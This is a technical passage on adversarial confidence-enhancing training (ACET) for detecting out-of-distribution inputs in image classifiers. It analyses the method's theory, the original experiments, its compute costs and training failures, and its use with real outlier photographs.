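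Latorre and colleagues proposed computing each weight update from several maximisers at once. There can be infinitely many maximisers (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 2024), so the method approximates the direction of steepest descent from a finite sample of them. On CIFAR-10, they found that robustness rose faster early in training and that training was more stable. But ordinary PGD training gave better results on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, as residual networks usually do, and they say that current theory can't explain this. The corollary's failure removes a justification for the usual weight update, but it's weak evidence that the update works badly in ACET.

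### What an approximate search loses

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the search finds the true maximum, whereas PGD finds at best a local one. Mądry and colleagues point out that a local maximum is still the true maximum of some smaller region, so the weight update lowers the loss there. It may not lower a higher peak elsewhere in the ball. The training loss for a noise image is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a weak search makes the worst case look better than it is.

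A bad stopping point can even halt learning. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with the loss max(0, θx)², where x is between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 2 and a step would reduce the loss. But a search that starts at x = 0 never moves, because the gradient with respect to x is zero there. The gradient with respect to θ is also zero, so θ stays at 1. ACET faces the same risk at noise images around which the network is flat and uniform, and such flat regions can also make attacks fail at test time.

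ReLU also breaks the smoothness assumption. Mădry and colleagues consider this harmless because the kinks have measure zero and training will practically never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* also gives a version of the theorem for functions with kinks, under some regularity conditions. In that version, every possible slope of φ is a weighted average of the slopes at the exact maximisers, so the theorem still requires at least one exact maximiser.

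The measure-zero argument is less convincing for ties between inputs, because minimising a maximum tends to create them. Training lowers the highest confidence peak until it is level with the next one.

Approximate searches have worked reasonably well in practice, though this experience comes from labelled images. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to PGD, but that adversarial training still seems to provide good robustness against the type of change used in training.

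### A larger radius than for labelled images

Ordinary adversarial training has to keep ε small enough that an image's original label is still correct after the image is altered. This is why Mądry and colleagues used only 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They note that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

The ACET search can raise the probability of any class, because noise has no label to preserve. The right output remains the uniform distribution however much the noise changes, provided it doesn't turn into a real image. Hein and colleagues could therefore use ε = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, almost ten times the radius Mądry and colleagues used. A larger ε makes the neighbourhood around each noise image fill more of the input box, so low confidence at its worst point is a stronger requirement.

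The radius is safe as long as no ball contains a real image. A real image is outside a ball if even one of its pixel values differs from that of the noise image at the centre by more than ε, so even a large ball can contain no real images. Rescaling the noise helps because it stretches each noise image to the full range, so that the image contains both a 0 and a 1. Every image in a ball of radius 0.3 must then have some value of at most 0.3 and another of at least 0.7, which excludes low-contrast photographs. At ε = 0.5 the rescaling no longer guarantees this, and uniform grey lies in every ball. At ε = 1 each ball covers the entire input box, including all the training images.

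If a ball contains a real image, ACET's search is likely to make the problem worse than in CEDA, which would draw that image only by chance. ACET searches for inputs with high confidence, and a trained classifier has high confidence on real images, so the search may well lead directly to that image.

A large radius could do harm even before the ball reaches the data. Suppose a real image is 0.5 away from a noise image, measured by the pixel that differs most. With two classes, a confidence of 0.99 at the real image requires a logit gap of 4.6, while the gap should be close to 0 throughout the ball. At ε = 0.3, the gap must grow to 4.6 over a distance of 0.2. At ε = 0.45, the distance is only 0.05, so the network must be four times as steep on average. Steep changes near real images make it easier for a small alteration to make a correct prediction wrong. Outlier photographs can lie much closer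 to the data than smoothed noise does, so a radius that is safe for noise may be too large for them.

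## What the original experiments found

In 2019, Hein and colleagues tested ACET with ε = 0.3 on four sets of small images. MNIST contains digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers sorted by digit, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects in 10 and 100 classes. They used a LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST, and ResNets, deeper networks whose blocks add their output to their input, for the other three. On each dataset they trained one classifier with plain training, one with CEDA and one with ACET, each for 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

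The tests used four kinds of foreign input: images from other datasets, fresh noise made with the training recipe, adversarial noise, and adversarial versions of the in-distribution test images. The search for adversarial noise took 200 steps, five times as many as in training. Hein and colleagues included adversarial noise because it can reveal whether a classifier has only adapted to the particular noise it saw in training.

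They had published a first set of results in 2018 with different settings. Those experiments covered only MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and training lasted 120 epochs. They used the noise variant with weaker smoothing, and the loss on the noise was cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which Augustin and colleagues also used later. The search took 20 steps in training and 40 in testing, with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the colour images. All classifiers, including the plain ones, used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that by itself reduces overconfidence somewhat. Several results differ sharply between the two years, which suggests that the results depend on these settings.

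### Adversarial noise

The table gives the MMC on adversarial noise, where the ideal is 0.1 for ten classes, and the error on ordinary test images:

| Trained on | Year | ε | MMC, plain | MMC, CEDA | MMC, ACET | Test error, plain / CEDA / ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 8.87% / 8.87% / 8.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2018 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.321 | 8.78% / 8.24% / 8.51% |
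| SVHN | 2018 | 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.229 | 3.47% / 3.45% / 3.63% |
| MNIST | 2018 | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.811 | 0.104 | 0.53% / 0.82% / 0.69% |

In the 2019 CIFAR-10 experiments, the adversarial search raised the plain classifier's confidence to almost 1 on every noise image and had nearly the same effect on the CEDA classifier. With ACET, the average confidence was 0.112. Confidence cannot fall below 0.1 with ten classes, so at most 3% of the adversarial noise images can have had a confidence of 0.5 or more.

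CEDA failed on the colour images even though it had learned its training task. On fresh noise, the 2018 CIFAR-10 classifier had an MMC of 0.277 with CEDA, against 0.791 with plain training. But a short distance from the noise images, there were still inputs on which the classifier was highly confident. Hein told CVPR Daily that after training on noise images alone, a search of the neighbourhood always finds high confidence.

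The 2019 results for MNIST are an exception. The mean maximum confidence (MMC) on adversarial noise was 0.102 with CEDA and 0.162 with ACET, so CEDA, which has no inner search, appears to do better on the inputs that the search is meant to handle. ACET's figure would result if 7% of the noise images reached full confidence and the rest stayed at 0.1. CEDA's would result if almost none reached full confidence.

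The search more likely failed on the CEDA classifier because the network's output is almost flat around the noise images. Researchers call this gradient masking, where confident inputs exist nearby but the attack doesn't find them. Taking 200 steps instead of 40 doesn't help if the first step has no gradient to follow. Results from the 2018 classifiers support this explanation, because at the same radius the search raised CEDA's average confidence to 0.811 and ACET's only to 0.104. CEDA also looked much less robust in later tests that included searches starting from confident inputs found on other classifiers.

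The same doubt applies to ACET, though less strongly. According to the *Supplement to “Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions”*, the search on CIFAR-100 either reached 100% confidence or made no progress. It succeeded in most cases against CEDA but only rarely against ACET. We would expect this pattern if the classifier's confidence were nearly flat around some noise images but not others. Where the search made no progress, the ball may contain no confident input, or it may contain one that the search couldn't reach.

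ACET's improvement on CIFAR-10 between the two years is also a little suspicious. A larger ball gives an attack more room to raise confidence, yet the average confidence fell from 0.321 to 0.112 when the radius tripled and the attack became five times longer. The smoother noise may be easier to tell apart from photographs, but the average would also fall if flat regions stopped the attack's search.

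Hein and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the three methods. ACET's lower error on CIFAR-10 in 2019 isn't evidence of a benefit, because the gap of 0.43 percentage points amounts to 43 of the 10,000 test images, and CEDA had the lowest error in 2018. But when Meinke and Hein retrained ACET around unsmoothed uniform noise with ε = 0.3, its error was 7.1% on CIFAR-10 and 26.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6% and 23.3% for plain training.

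### From noise to real images

Users of a classifier are more likely to feed it the wrong kind of photograph than a noise image. ACET can only help with such photographs if the uncertainty it teaches on noise carries over to them. For the 2019 CIFAR-10 classifier, this depended entirely on the photographs:

- On house numbers from SVHN, the MMC fell from 0.800 with plain training to 0.263 with ACET.
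- On CIFAR-100 photographs, it was 0.764 with both. The AUROC was 0.856 with plain training and 0.852 with ACET.

The training loss allows this outcome. A network can satisfy both terms of the loss by detecting whatever separates smooth blotches from photographs of objects, and classifying anything that looks like such a photograph as usual. CIFAR-100 images contain the fur, wheels and backgrounds that the network uses to recognise CIFAR-10 classes, so the noise term doesn't discourage confident predictions on them. The balls around the noise images don't reach them either. House numbers are often blurred shapes on a plain background, so they resemble smoothed noise more than most animal photographs do.

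If this explanation is right, the kind of noise should matter, and the 2018 results suggest that it does. With weaker smoothing and a smaller ball, ACET hardly changed the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on house numbers. These are the MMCs on other datasets from that year:

| Trained on | Tested on | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.655 | 0.517 | 0.211 |
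| MNIST | Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 0.821 | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.496 | 0.138 | 0.100 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.698 | 0.484 | 0.570 |
| SVHN | Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.686 | 0.293 | 0.411 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.709 | 0.729 | 0.725 |

Too much changed between the two years to credit the smoother noise alone for the better result on house numbers. The larger radius can't be the whole explanation either, because Hein and colleagues also saw CEDA's confidences on house numbers shift downwards in 2019, and CEDA doesn't use a ball around each noise point.

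Training on noise transfers best to images that differ most from the training data. A digit classifier can learn from noise alone to give low confidence to anything that isn't a white stroke on black, which rules out a photograph of a frog. In 2019, the MNIST classifier trained with ACET gave no greyscale photograph a confidence above 40.4%, whereas the plain classifier's confidence reached 99.6%. The CIFAR-10 classifier has no such simple way to rule out a photograph of a classroom, and in 2018 its AUROC against classrooms was slightly worse with ACET (0.880) than with plain training (0.889).

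High confidence on handwritten letters is sometimes right, because an "o" can look exactly like a 0 and an "i" exactly like a 1, so an MMC of 0.1 would be the wrong target for this dataset. Hein and colleagues therefore also looked separately at the letters a to d, which generally don't look like digits. The ones on which the classifiers were most confident, at close to 100% with both plain training and ACET, were badly written letters that happened to resemble digits.

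The table also gives little support to the idea that the inner search extends uncertainty from noise to real images. The search helps a great deal on clothing images, but the SVHN classifier is less confident on both sets of photographs when trained with CEDA than with ACET. The search makes the classifier uncertain in more of the space around the noise, but real photographs do not necessarily lie there.

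Meinke and Hein's retrained ACET gives a further warning about the choice of noise. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution, they compared it with their own plain classifier, which was better than the one of 2019:

| OOD inputs | AUROC, plain | AUROC, ACET around unsmoothed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed uniform noise | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.965 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | 0.958 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.853 |

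The classifier became perfect at detecting the noise it had trained on and worse at detecting everything else, including blurred noise. Results were more mixed with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, where the AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.788 to 0.846. Still, low confidence in balls around one type of noise doesn't guarantee low confidence on another type, let alone on photographs. Later versions of ACET replaced the noise with real images for this reason, and *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* reports much better results from a large collection of photographs than from smoothed noise.

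### Adversarial versions of test images

Hein and colleagues also attacked the in-distribution test images, with the same radius as in ACET training. ACET does not directly prepare a classifier for this attack, because it trains on labelled images only in their original form. They hoped it would help anyway, because an altered image typically lies slightly off the set of natural images and is in that sense also out-of-distribution.

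In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, the plain and CEDA classifiers remained very confident on these images, while ACET's MMC was 0.633. Its AUROC for distinguishing them from genuine test images by confidence was 0.512, close to chance. The classifier may have assigned similar confidences to both groups, but an AUROC near 0.5 would also result if half of the altered images had higher confidence than almost all genuine ones and the other half had lower confidence. In that case, a user who rejected predictions below a threshold would catch about half of the attacks and accept the rest.

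The effect is unstable across versions. The table shows ACET's MMC on adversarial test images:

| Trained on | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.256 | 0.854 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

On MNIST, the 2018 classifier separated altered from genuine digits with an AUROC of 0.961, which Hein and colleagues took as a sign that their models had become more reliable. A year later, most of the effect on MNIST had disappeared at the same radius, while the effect on CIFAR-10 had grown. The noise, the loss and the length of the attack all differ between the columns, so we can't tell from the figures which of them mattered.

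The figure of 0.633 also can't be the average maximum confidence in the ball around a test image, because the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images already average about 0.95. Attacks on labelled images usually work by making the correct class less probable, and on the way from one class to another they can get stuck in a region where the classifier is uncertain. ACET creates such regions around noise, and the result suggests that on CIFAR-10 they extend some way towards the real images.

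These results give little evidence about whether the classifier still picks the right class under attack, which is the usual sense of robustness, because neither MMC nor AUROC depends on which class it picks. At a radius of 0.3, an altered photograph may also no longer clearly show its original subject, in which case low confidence is reasonable. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* later combined ACET with adversarial training on the labelled images, which addresses wrong classifications directly.

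### Scaling an input until the classifier is certain

In the last experiment, Hein and colleagues (2019) tested Theorem 3.1 by scaling random noise images x and finding the smallest factor α at which the classifier reached 99.9% confidence on αx. On CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 with plain training and 45.3 with ACET. On CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 with both.

If logit gaps grow in proportion to α, a temperature of 5.6 would have produced the same increase from 8.1 to 45.3 without extra training. The CIFAR-100 result is worse because ACET lowered confidence in balls around noise but did not make the typical ray from the origin any safer.

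The 2018 classifiers needed these median factors, computed over 10,000 noise images:

| Trained on | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.58 | 851 | 7,584 |
| SVHN | 8.92 | 285 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.16 | 15.4 | 55.2 |

On MNIST, the factor by which an input must be scaled up before the classifier becomes nearly certain is over 2,000 times larger with ACET than with plain training, so training inside the image box can have a large effect far outside it. The size of this effect seems accidental, since the training loss has no term for inputs outside the box. On SVHN, the factor was 15 times larger with CEDA than with ACET, although ACET had far lower confidence on adversarial noise.

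An image classifier that checks the range of its pixel values would reject most of these scaled inputs. For data without such limits, the experiment confirms that ACET can increase the scaling needed to make the classifier overconfident, but can't prevent overconfidence entirely.

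## What the inner search costs and how training fails

In the 2019 experiments, every noise image went through a 40-step search before it contributed to a weight update. Each step runs the network forwards to compute the logits and backwards to compute a gradient, and the two together make one pass. With λ noise images per labelled image and T search steps, ACET needs

passes per labelled image = 1 + λ(T + 1)

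The labelled image takes one pass. Each noise image takes T passes in the search and one more for the weight update. With λ = 1 and 40 steps, this gives:

| Training | Formula | Passes per labelled image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 |
| CEDA or Outlier Exposure (OE) | 1 + λ | 2 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | T + 1 | 41 |
| ACET | 1 + λ(T + 1) | 42 |

Ten steps would reduce ACET's count to 12 passes and five steps to 7, savings of 71% and 83%.

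With its published settings, ACET needs about five times as many passes per image as the standard adversarial training Mądry and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, which used 7 steps, or 8 passes per image. Hein and colleagues describe the two methods as similar in complexity, which is true if both use the same number of steps.

The count somewhat overstates the compute the search needs. In a typical layer, computing the gradient for the layer's inputs takes about as much compute as the forward pass, and so does computing the gradient for its weights. The search holds the weights fixed, so it can skip the weight gradients. A search step then takes about two-thirds of the compute of a full pass, and ACET takes about 29 times as much compute as plain training instead of 42 times.

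The extra cost ends with training. A finished ACET classifier computes its confidence in a single forward pass, like any other.

### Measured training times

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, estimated average training times for a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers. They used RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards and real images as outliers:

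| Training | Hours |
|---|---|
| Plain | 2.5 |
| OE | 5 |
| ACET | 17 |
| ATOM | 21 |

ACET took 17 hours, 6.8 times as long as plain training and 3.4 times as long as OE. By the counts above, a 40-step search would take about 70 to 100 hours, so ACET probably ran with only a few steps. ATOM, the group's own method, took longer than ACET although it attacks only half of each batch. It also runs the network on 400,000 candidate outliers per epoch to select 100,000 of them.

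### Trading strength for speed

The simplest way to reduce computation is to train for fewer epochs. For *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein trained their SVHN and CIFAR-10 classifiers for 100 epochs with ACET and for 420 with plain training or OE. With 40 search steps, ACET takes roughly 4,000 passes per labelled image, compared with 840 for OE and 420 for plain training, so it needs about ten times as much computation as plain training.

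Using fewer steps saves more computation, but each step must be longer to cover the same ball. The step size of 2ε/41 that Bitterwolf and colleagues used for 40 steps would become 2ε/6 for five, or 0.1 at ε = 0.3. In the linear example from earlier, a step of this size changes the logit gap by up to 3.1, so a five-step search could easily jump over a narrow peak in confidence. A smaller radius makes a short search more reliable without changing the number of passes, but training then encourages low confidence in a smaller neighbourhood.

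Restarts multiply the computation the search needs unless each run is shortened. Two runs of 40 steps need 82 passes per labelled image, compared with 42 for either one run of 40 or two runs of 20. Splitting 40 steps into two runs makes the search more likely to find a different peak but less likely to reach the top of the one it is climbing. Restarts can also run in parallel on a graphics card with spare capacity, whereas the steps of a single run must be done in sequence.

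Lowering λ reduces the number of noise images, to 21.5 at λ = 0.5, but also weakens the noise term. Bitterwolf and colleagues separate the two effects by averaging the loss over the outliers and multiplying it by a separate weight, so one could use half as many outliers and double their weight. The parameter updates would then be noisier because they would depend on fewer outliers.

Leaving some outliers unaltered can also reduce computation. Chen and colleagues attack half of each batch so that their detector performs well on both altered and unaltered images. If ACET attacked half its outliers, it would need 22 passes instead of 42. When Bitterwolf and colleagues train on proven bounds, they enforce the worst case only on the easier outliers in a batch, since it makes little sense to demand low confidence all around an image that already looks like one of the classes. ACET could do the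 same, but it would save time only if it ranked the outliers before the search, for example by the classifier's confidence on the unaltered images.

### Single steps and reused gradients

Two well-known methods greatly reduce the computation needed for ordinary adversarial training. Single-step training replaces the search with one step of size ε, which would reduce ACET's count to 3 passes. Gradient reuse computes the gradients for both the weights and the pixels in one backward pass. It keeps the same batch for several updates and changes both the weights and the images each time. For ACET this would take 2 passes per labelled image and update, as in CEDA. However, the weights would change after every search step, and keeping each noise image for m updates would reduce the variety of the noise by a factor of m.

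Single-step training on labelled images can fail in a way researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Within a short stretch of training, the network's accuracy under multi-step attacks can drop to almost zero, while its accuracy under single-step attacks remains high.

The same thing could happen in ACET. Suppose a two-class network's logit gap is 0 at a noise image, rises to 5 halfway to the edge of the ball and falls back to 0 at the edge. The gradient at the noise image points towards the edge, and a single step of size ε lands there. The search finds a confidence of 0.5, the lowest possible, so training has nothing to correct. A search with 40 steps of 0.0075 would reach the halfway point after 20 steps and find a confidence of 0.993. Keeping the best input doesn't help the single-step search, which visits only the centre and the edge.

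The risk may well be greater for ACET than for ordinary adversarial training. At ε = 0.3, a single step is almost ten times as long as the usual radius for labelled CIFAR-10 images, and the gradient at the starting point is a poorer guide at that distance. Gradient reuse takes several shorter steps, which makes this failure less likely, but it can still overfit if the steps are too long or the network changes too much between them.

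### When the search stops finding confident inputs

Even long searches can fail. According to *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, ACET is difficult to train in general. Augustin, Meinke and Hein could not train a 50-layer residual network (ResNet50) with good worst-case detection on CIFAR-10, because the attack seemed to fail at some point during training. They did not have this problem with the smaller ResNet18 and a shorter schedule of 100 epochs. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet18 also failed despite several attempts with different search schedules and data augmentation, so they left ACET out of that comparison.

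They took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of photographs from the web, and consider this a much harder task than using smoothed noise. The search covered an l2 ball of radius 1, so the squares of all pixel changes could add up to at most 1. They found that 20 search steps were often too few to get close to the maximum, and that the network then gradually became less robust.

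This can happen because the loss on noise has no gradient when the search stops at an input with uniform output, even if it has missed a confident input elsewhere in the ball. The classification loss keeps widening the logit gaps on labelled images, which may make the classifier even more confident on the missed input.

Training can also cause gradient masking, because a weight update that only keeps the search from finding a confident input still lowers the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that all the units in some layer may be off around an outlier, which makes every gradient zero. This is unlikely around labelled images, since a network that predicts well can hardly be constant throughout the ball. This may partly explain why Augustin and colleagues had no stability problems when they attacked labelled images as well.

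Running a stronger attack on a few outliers during training could reveal the problem, which the training loss can't do because it depends on the search that is failing. In their final tests, Bitterwolf and colleagues used 500 steps and five restarts, or 2,500 passes per image. Checking 100 outliers this way would take 250,000 passes, about an eighth of one ACET epoch on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

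### Collapse to uniform predictions

Augustin and colleagues tried to stabilise the ResNet50's training by adding five search steps each time they lowered the learning rate, up to a total of 40. Training remained very unstable, and repeated runs ended with a mean confidence close to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 test images, which means the network was almost completely uncertain about the images it was supposed to classify.

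This collapse can lower the total loss. With ten classes and λ = 1, a network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every input has a classification loss of log 10, or 2.30. Its cross-entropy to uniform on the outliers is also 2.30, the minimum, so its total loss is 4.61. A perfect classifier has a classification loss of 0, but if the search finds inputs around the outliers where its confidence is 0.946, and the other nine classes share the rest equally, its outlier loss alone is 4.61. At any higher confidence, the uniform network has the lower total loss.

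The threshold is lower early in training. If the classification loss is still 1.5, a confidence of only 0.70 around the outliers is enough to make uniform predictions the better option. Later in training, if the search suddenly starts finding peaks it had missed, the outlier loss would jump, which could also make uniform predictions the better option.

The original ACET loss offers some protection against collapse. Maximal log-confidence lies between −2.30 and 0, so a uniform network has a total loss of 2.30 − 2.30 = 0. A perfect classifier's total loss is also 0 if it is fully certain at every input the search finds, and lower otherwise. With cross-entropy to uniform, the outlier loss has no upper limit. This may be one reason the later version of ACET is prone to collapse, though the photographs also make its task harder.

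Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced the loss in stages. They trained for two epochs on labelled images alone, then for four epochs with outliers but no inner search, before using the full ACET loss. By the time the search starts, the classification loss has already fallen, so collapsing to uniform predictions would raise it more. The network is also less confident at the outliers themselves, so the search starts from a less confident point. When the same group added the loss on proven bounds all at once, they saw networks collapse to uniform predictions without recovering.

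### Lower confidence on genuine images

Successful training has a milder form of the same side effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all their classifiers except the plain ones with tiny images as outliers, including those trained with CEDA. On the in-distribution test images they found:

| Trained on | Measure | Plain | CEDA | OE | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | Mean confidence | 95.1% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 71.8% |
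| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy | 90.1% | 88.6% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.03 | Mean confidence | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| SVHN, ε = 0.03 | Accuracy | 95.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Mean confidence | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with ACET usually picks the right class, but its mean confidence is 17.5 percentage points below its accuracy. A user who accepted only predictions with confidence above 90%, a sensible threshold for the plain classifier, would reject many correct ones.

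OE and CEDA also lower confidence on CIFAR-10, as one would expect, since the tiny images used as outliers still included some pictures of CIFAR-10 objects after filtering. The further drop from 85.1% to 71.8% with ACET probably comes largely from the inner search. The search raises confidence around an outlier by adding traces of the features that the network uses to recognise a class. Training then makes the network less responsive to weak versions of these features, which some genuine images also have. ACET's shorter training schedule may account for part of the drop, since networks tend to grow more confident the longer they train.

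The kind of outlier matters more here than the radius. With smoothed noise and ε = 0.3, the CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 94.8% on test images, almost the same as the plain classifier's 94.9%. Confidence fell far more with real photographs, even at ε = 0.01.

Accuracy suffers less. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) write in *HALO* that every method that effectively improves accuracy under attack significantly reduces it on unaltered images. ACET doesn't alter the labelled images, and its accuracy differs from that of plain training by less than one point on all three datasets in the table. Augustin and colleagues measured a larger gap on CIFAR-10, 94.1% for ACET against 96.2% for plain training, but the comparison is between a ResNet18 and a ResNet50. On SVHN, where both used a ResNet18, ACET was slightly better, at 97.8% against 97.3%.

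The search can also make a classifier worse at detecting unaltered outliers. Chen and colleagues measured the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, averaged over six sets of OOD images. For CIFAR-10, the rate was 3.7% with OE and 12.3% with ACET. When they attacked the OOD images, it rose to 99.9% with OE and 74.5% with ACET. A user who expects no attacks would therefore be better off with OE, which also trained in less than a third of the time.

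### Larger images and more classes

Augustin and colleagues also trained ACET on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the classes of ImageNet photographs into nine broader ones, such as dogs and frogs. The images have 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many as CIFAR-10 images. To limit the computation, the researchers used only 10 search steps of length 1 in an l2 ball of radius 7. The remaining ImageNet classes served as outliers.

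This time a ResNet50 trained successfully. Its accuracy was 96.2%, against 96.6% for plain training and 97.2% for OE. Its worst-case AUROC, measured after an attack replaces each OOD image with the highest-confidence input it can find in the ball, averaged 0.875, against 0.018 for OE. So the network's depth alone can't explain the failure on CIFAR-10. The outliers may have been easier to tell apart from the classes, or the shorter schedule of 75 epochs may have helped.

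The number of classes might matter too, because more classes can mean more separate peaks for the search to miss. The failure on CIFAR-100 fits this explanation, but Chen and colleagues had partial success on the same dataset with a DenseNet and tiny images as outliers. Under attack, their ACET classifier reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for OE. The results on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes, don't show how well the search would work with a thousand classes or with a vision transformer.

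The full ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images, so 75 epochs of plain training take about 96 million passes. Using one outlier per labelled image, ACET would need about 1.15 billion passes with 10 search steps per outlier and about 4 billion with 40.

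## Replacing noise with real, selected or generated outliers

ACET's inner search can start from any image that belongs to none of the classes, but noise has practical advantages. A short program can produce as much of it as training needs, nobody has to guess which out-of-distribution inputs the classifier will meet, and a noise image almost never shows a member of a class. Some fields offer few alternatives. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) points out that real anomalies are scarce and hard to obtain in medical imaging. In other fields, someone has to scrape, curate or download suitable images, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions in the task, and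 that accommodating a wide variety of them can reduce the classifier's accuracy.

The best argument for real images is that they are more like the inputs a classifier will meet. They share edges, textures and lighting with the in-distribution images, so a network can't lower the outlier loss just by learning to recognise noise. In the 2019 experiments, classifiers trained to be uncertain on smoothed noise were also uncertain on images of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-100 photographs.

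### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested real outliers without an inner search. Outlier Exposure (OE) adds a second term to the classification loss, the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's predictions on the outliers, with a weight of 0.5 for images. In most of the image experiments, they trained a classifier normally and then fine-tuned it with outliers for 10 epochs.

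For SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, whose photographs have 32 by 32 pixels. For larger images, they used ImageNet-22K, the version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, after removing the images in the standard 1,000-class version. The table gives the AUROC averaged over several kinds of foreign images:

| Trained on | Outliers | AUROC before OE | AUROC after OE |
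|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The outliers didn't have to resemble the test images. The SVHN classifier became better at detecting emojis, although its training outliers were all natural photographs.

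The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10 CIFAR-100 classes, the area under its precision-recall curve (another detection score where higher is better) was 0.785. It rose to 0.851 with 30 classes, and adding more classes barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the tiny images worked almost as well as using more.

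Artificial outliers did worse than real ones. A classifier trained with noisy copies of its training images as outliers quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. Using images from a generative network trained to produce examples near the decision boundary raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896, and fine-tuning the same classifier with real outliers then raised it to 0.972. These experiments used neither smoothed noise nor an inner search, so they don't establish whether the same holds for ACET.

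### ACET with photographs

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein found that ACET gave much better results with 80 Million Tiny Images than with smoothed noise, and that replacing maximal log-confidence with cross-entropy to uniform also helped. In 2019, training around noise had not lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs at all. With ACET around photographs, mean confidence was 0.253, against 0.790 with plain training, though the comparison with 2019 is rough.

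These are the AUROCs that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a radius of 0.01 for the worst case:

| OOD images | Plain | OE | ACET | OE, worst case | ACET, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.843 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.110 | 0.745 |
| SVHN | 0.877 | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.037 | 0.880 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.889 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.200 | 0.912 |

OE is slightly better on unaltered photographs, but a barely visible change to them makes its confidence useless for detecting outliers. So the inner search is still needed even with better outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues write ACET's objective with an outlier dataset in place of noise, as if the method had originally been defined that way.

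The CIFAR-100 row overstates how well both methods work, because CIFAR-100 is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images and the training outliers come from the same source, though they exclude the test photographs. House numbers and classrooms are a fairer test of whether low confidence extends to new kinds of images.

Training on photographs as outliers doesn't fully protect a classifier against noise either. For SVHN classifiers trained with tiny images as outliers, the worst-case AUROC against uniform noise was 0.963 with ACET and 0.993 with CEDA.

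### Class members among the outliers

Hendrycks et al. and Bitterwolf et al. both removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images before training. This eliminated copies but left some other photographs of CIFAR-10 objects. Bitterwolf et al. used 50 million outliers, too many to check by hand.

A few class members left among the outliers should do little harm to OE. If images like those in CIFAR-10 are 100 times rarer among the outliers than among the labelled images, and λ = 1, the formula from Meinke and Hein gives a clear image of one of the ten classes a probability of 0.991 for its correct class. The inner search increases the overlap, because it can also move an outlier that merely resembles a class closer to that class.

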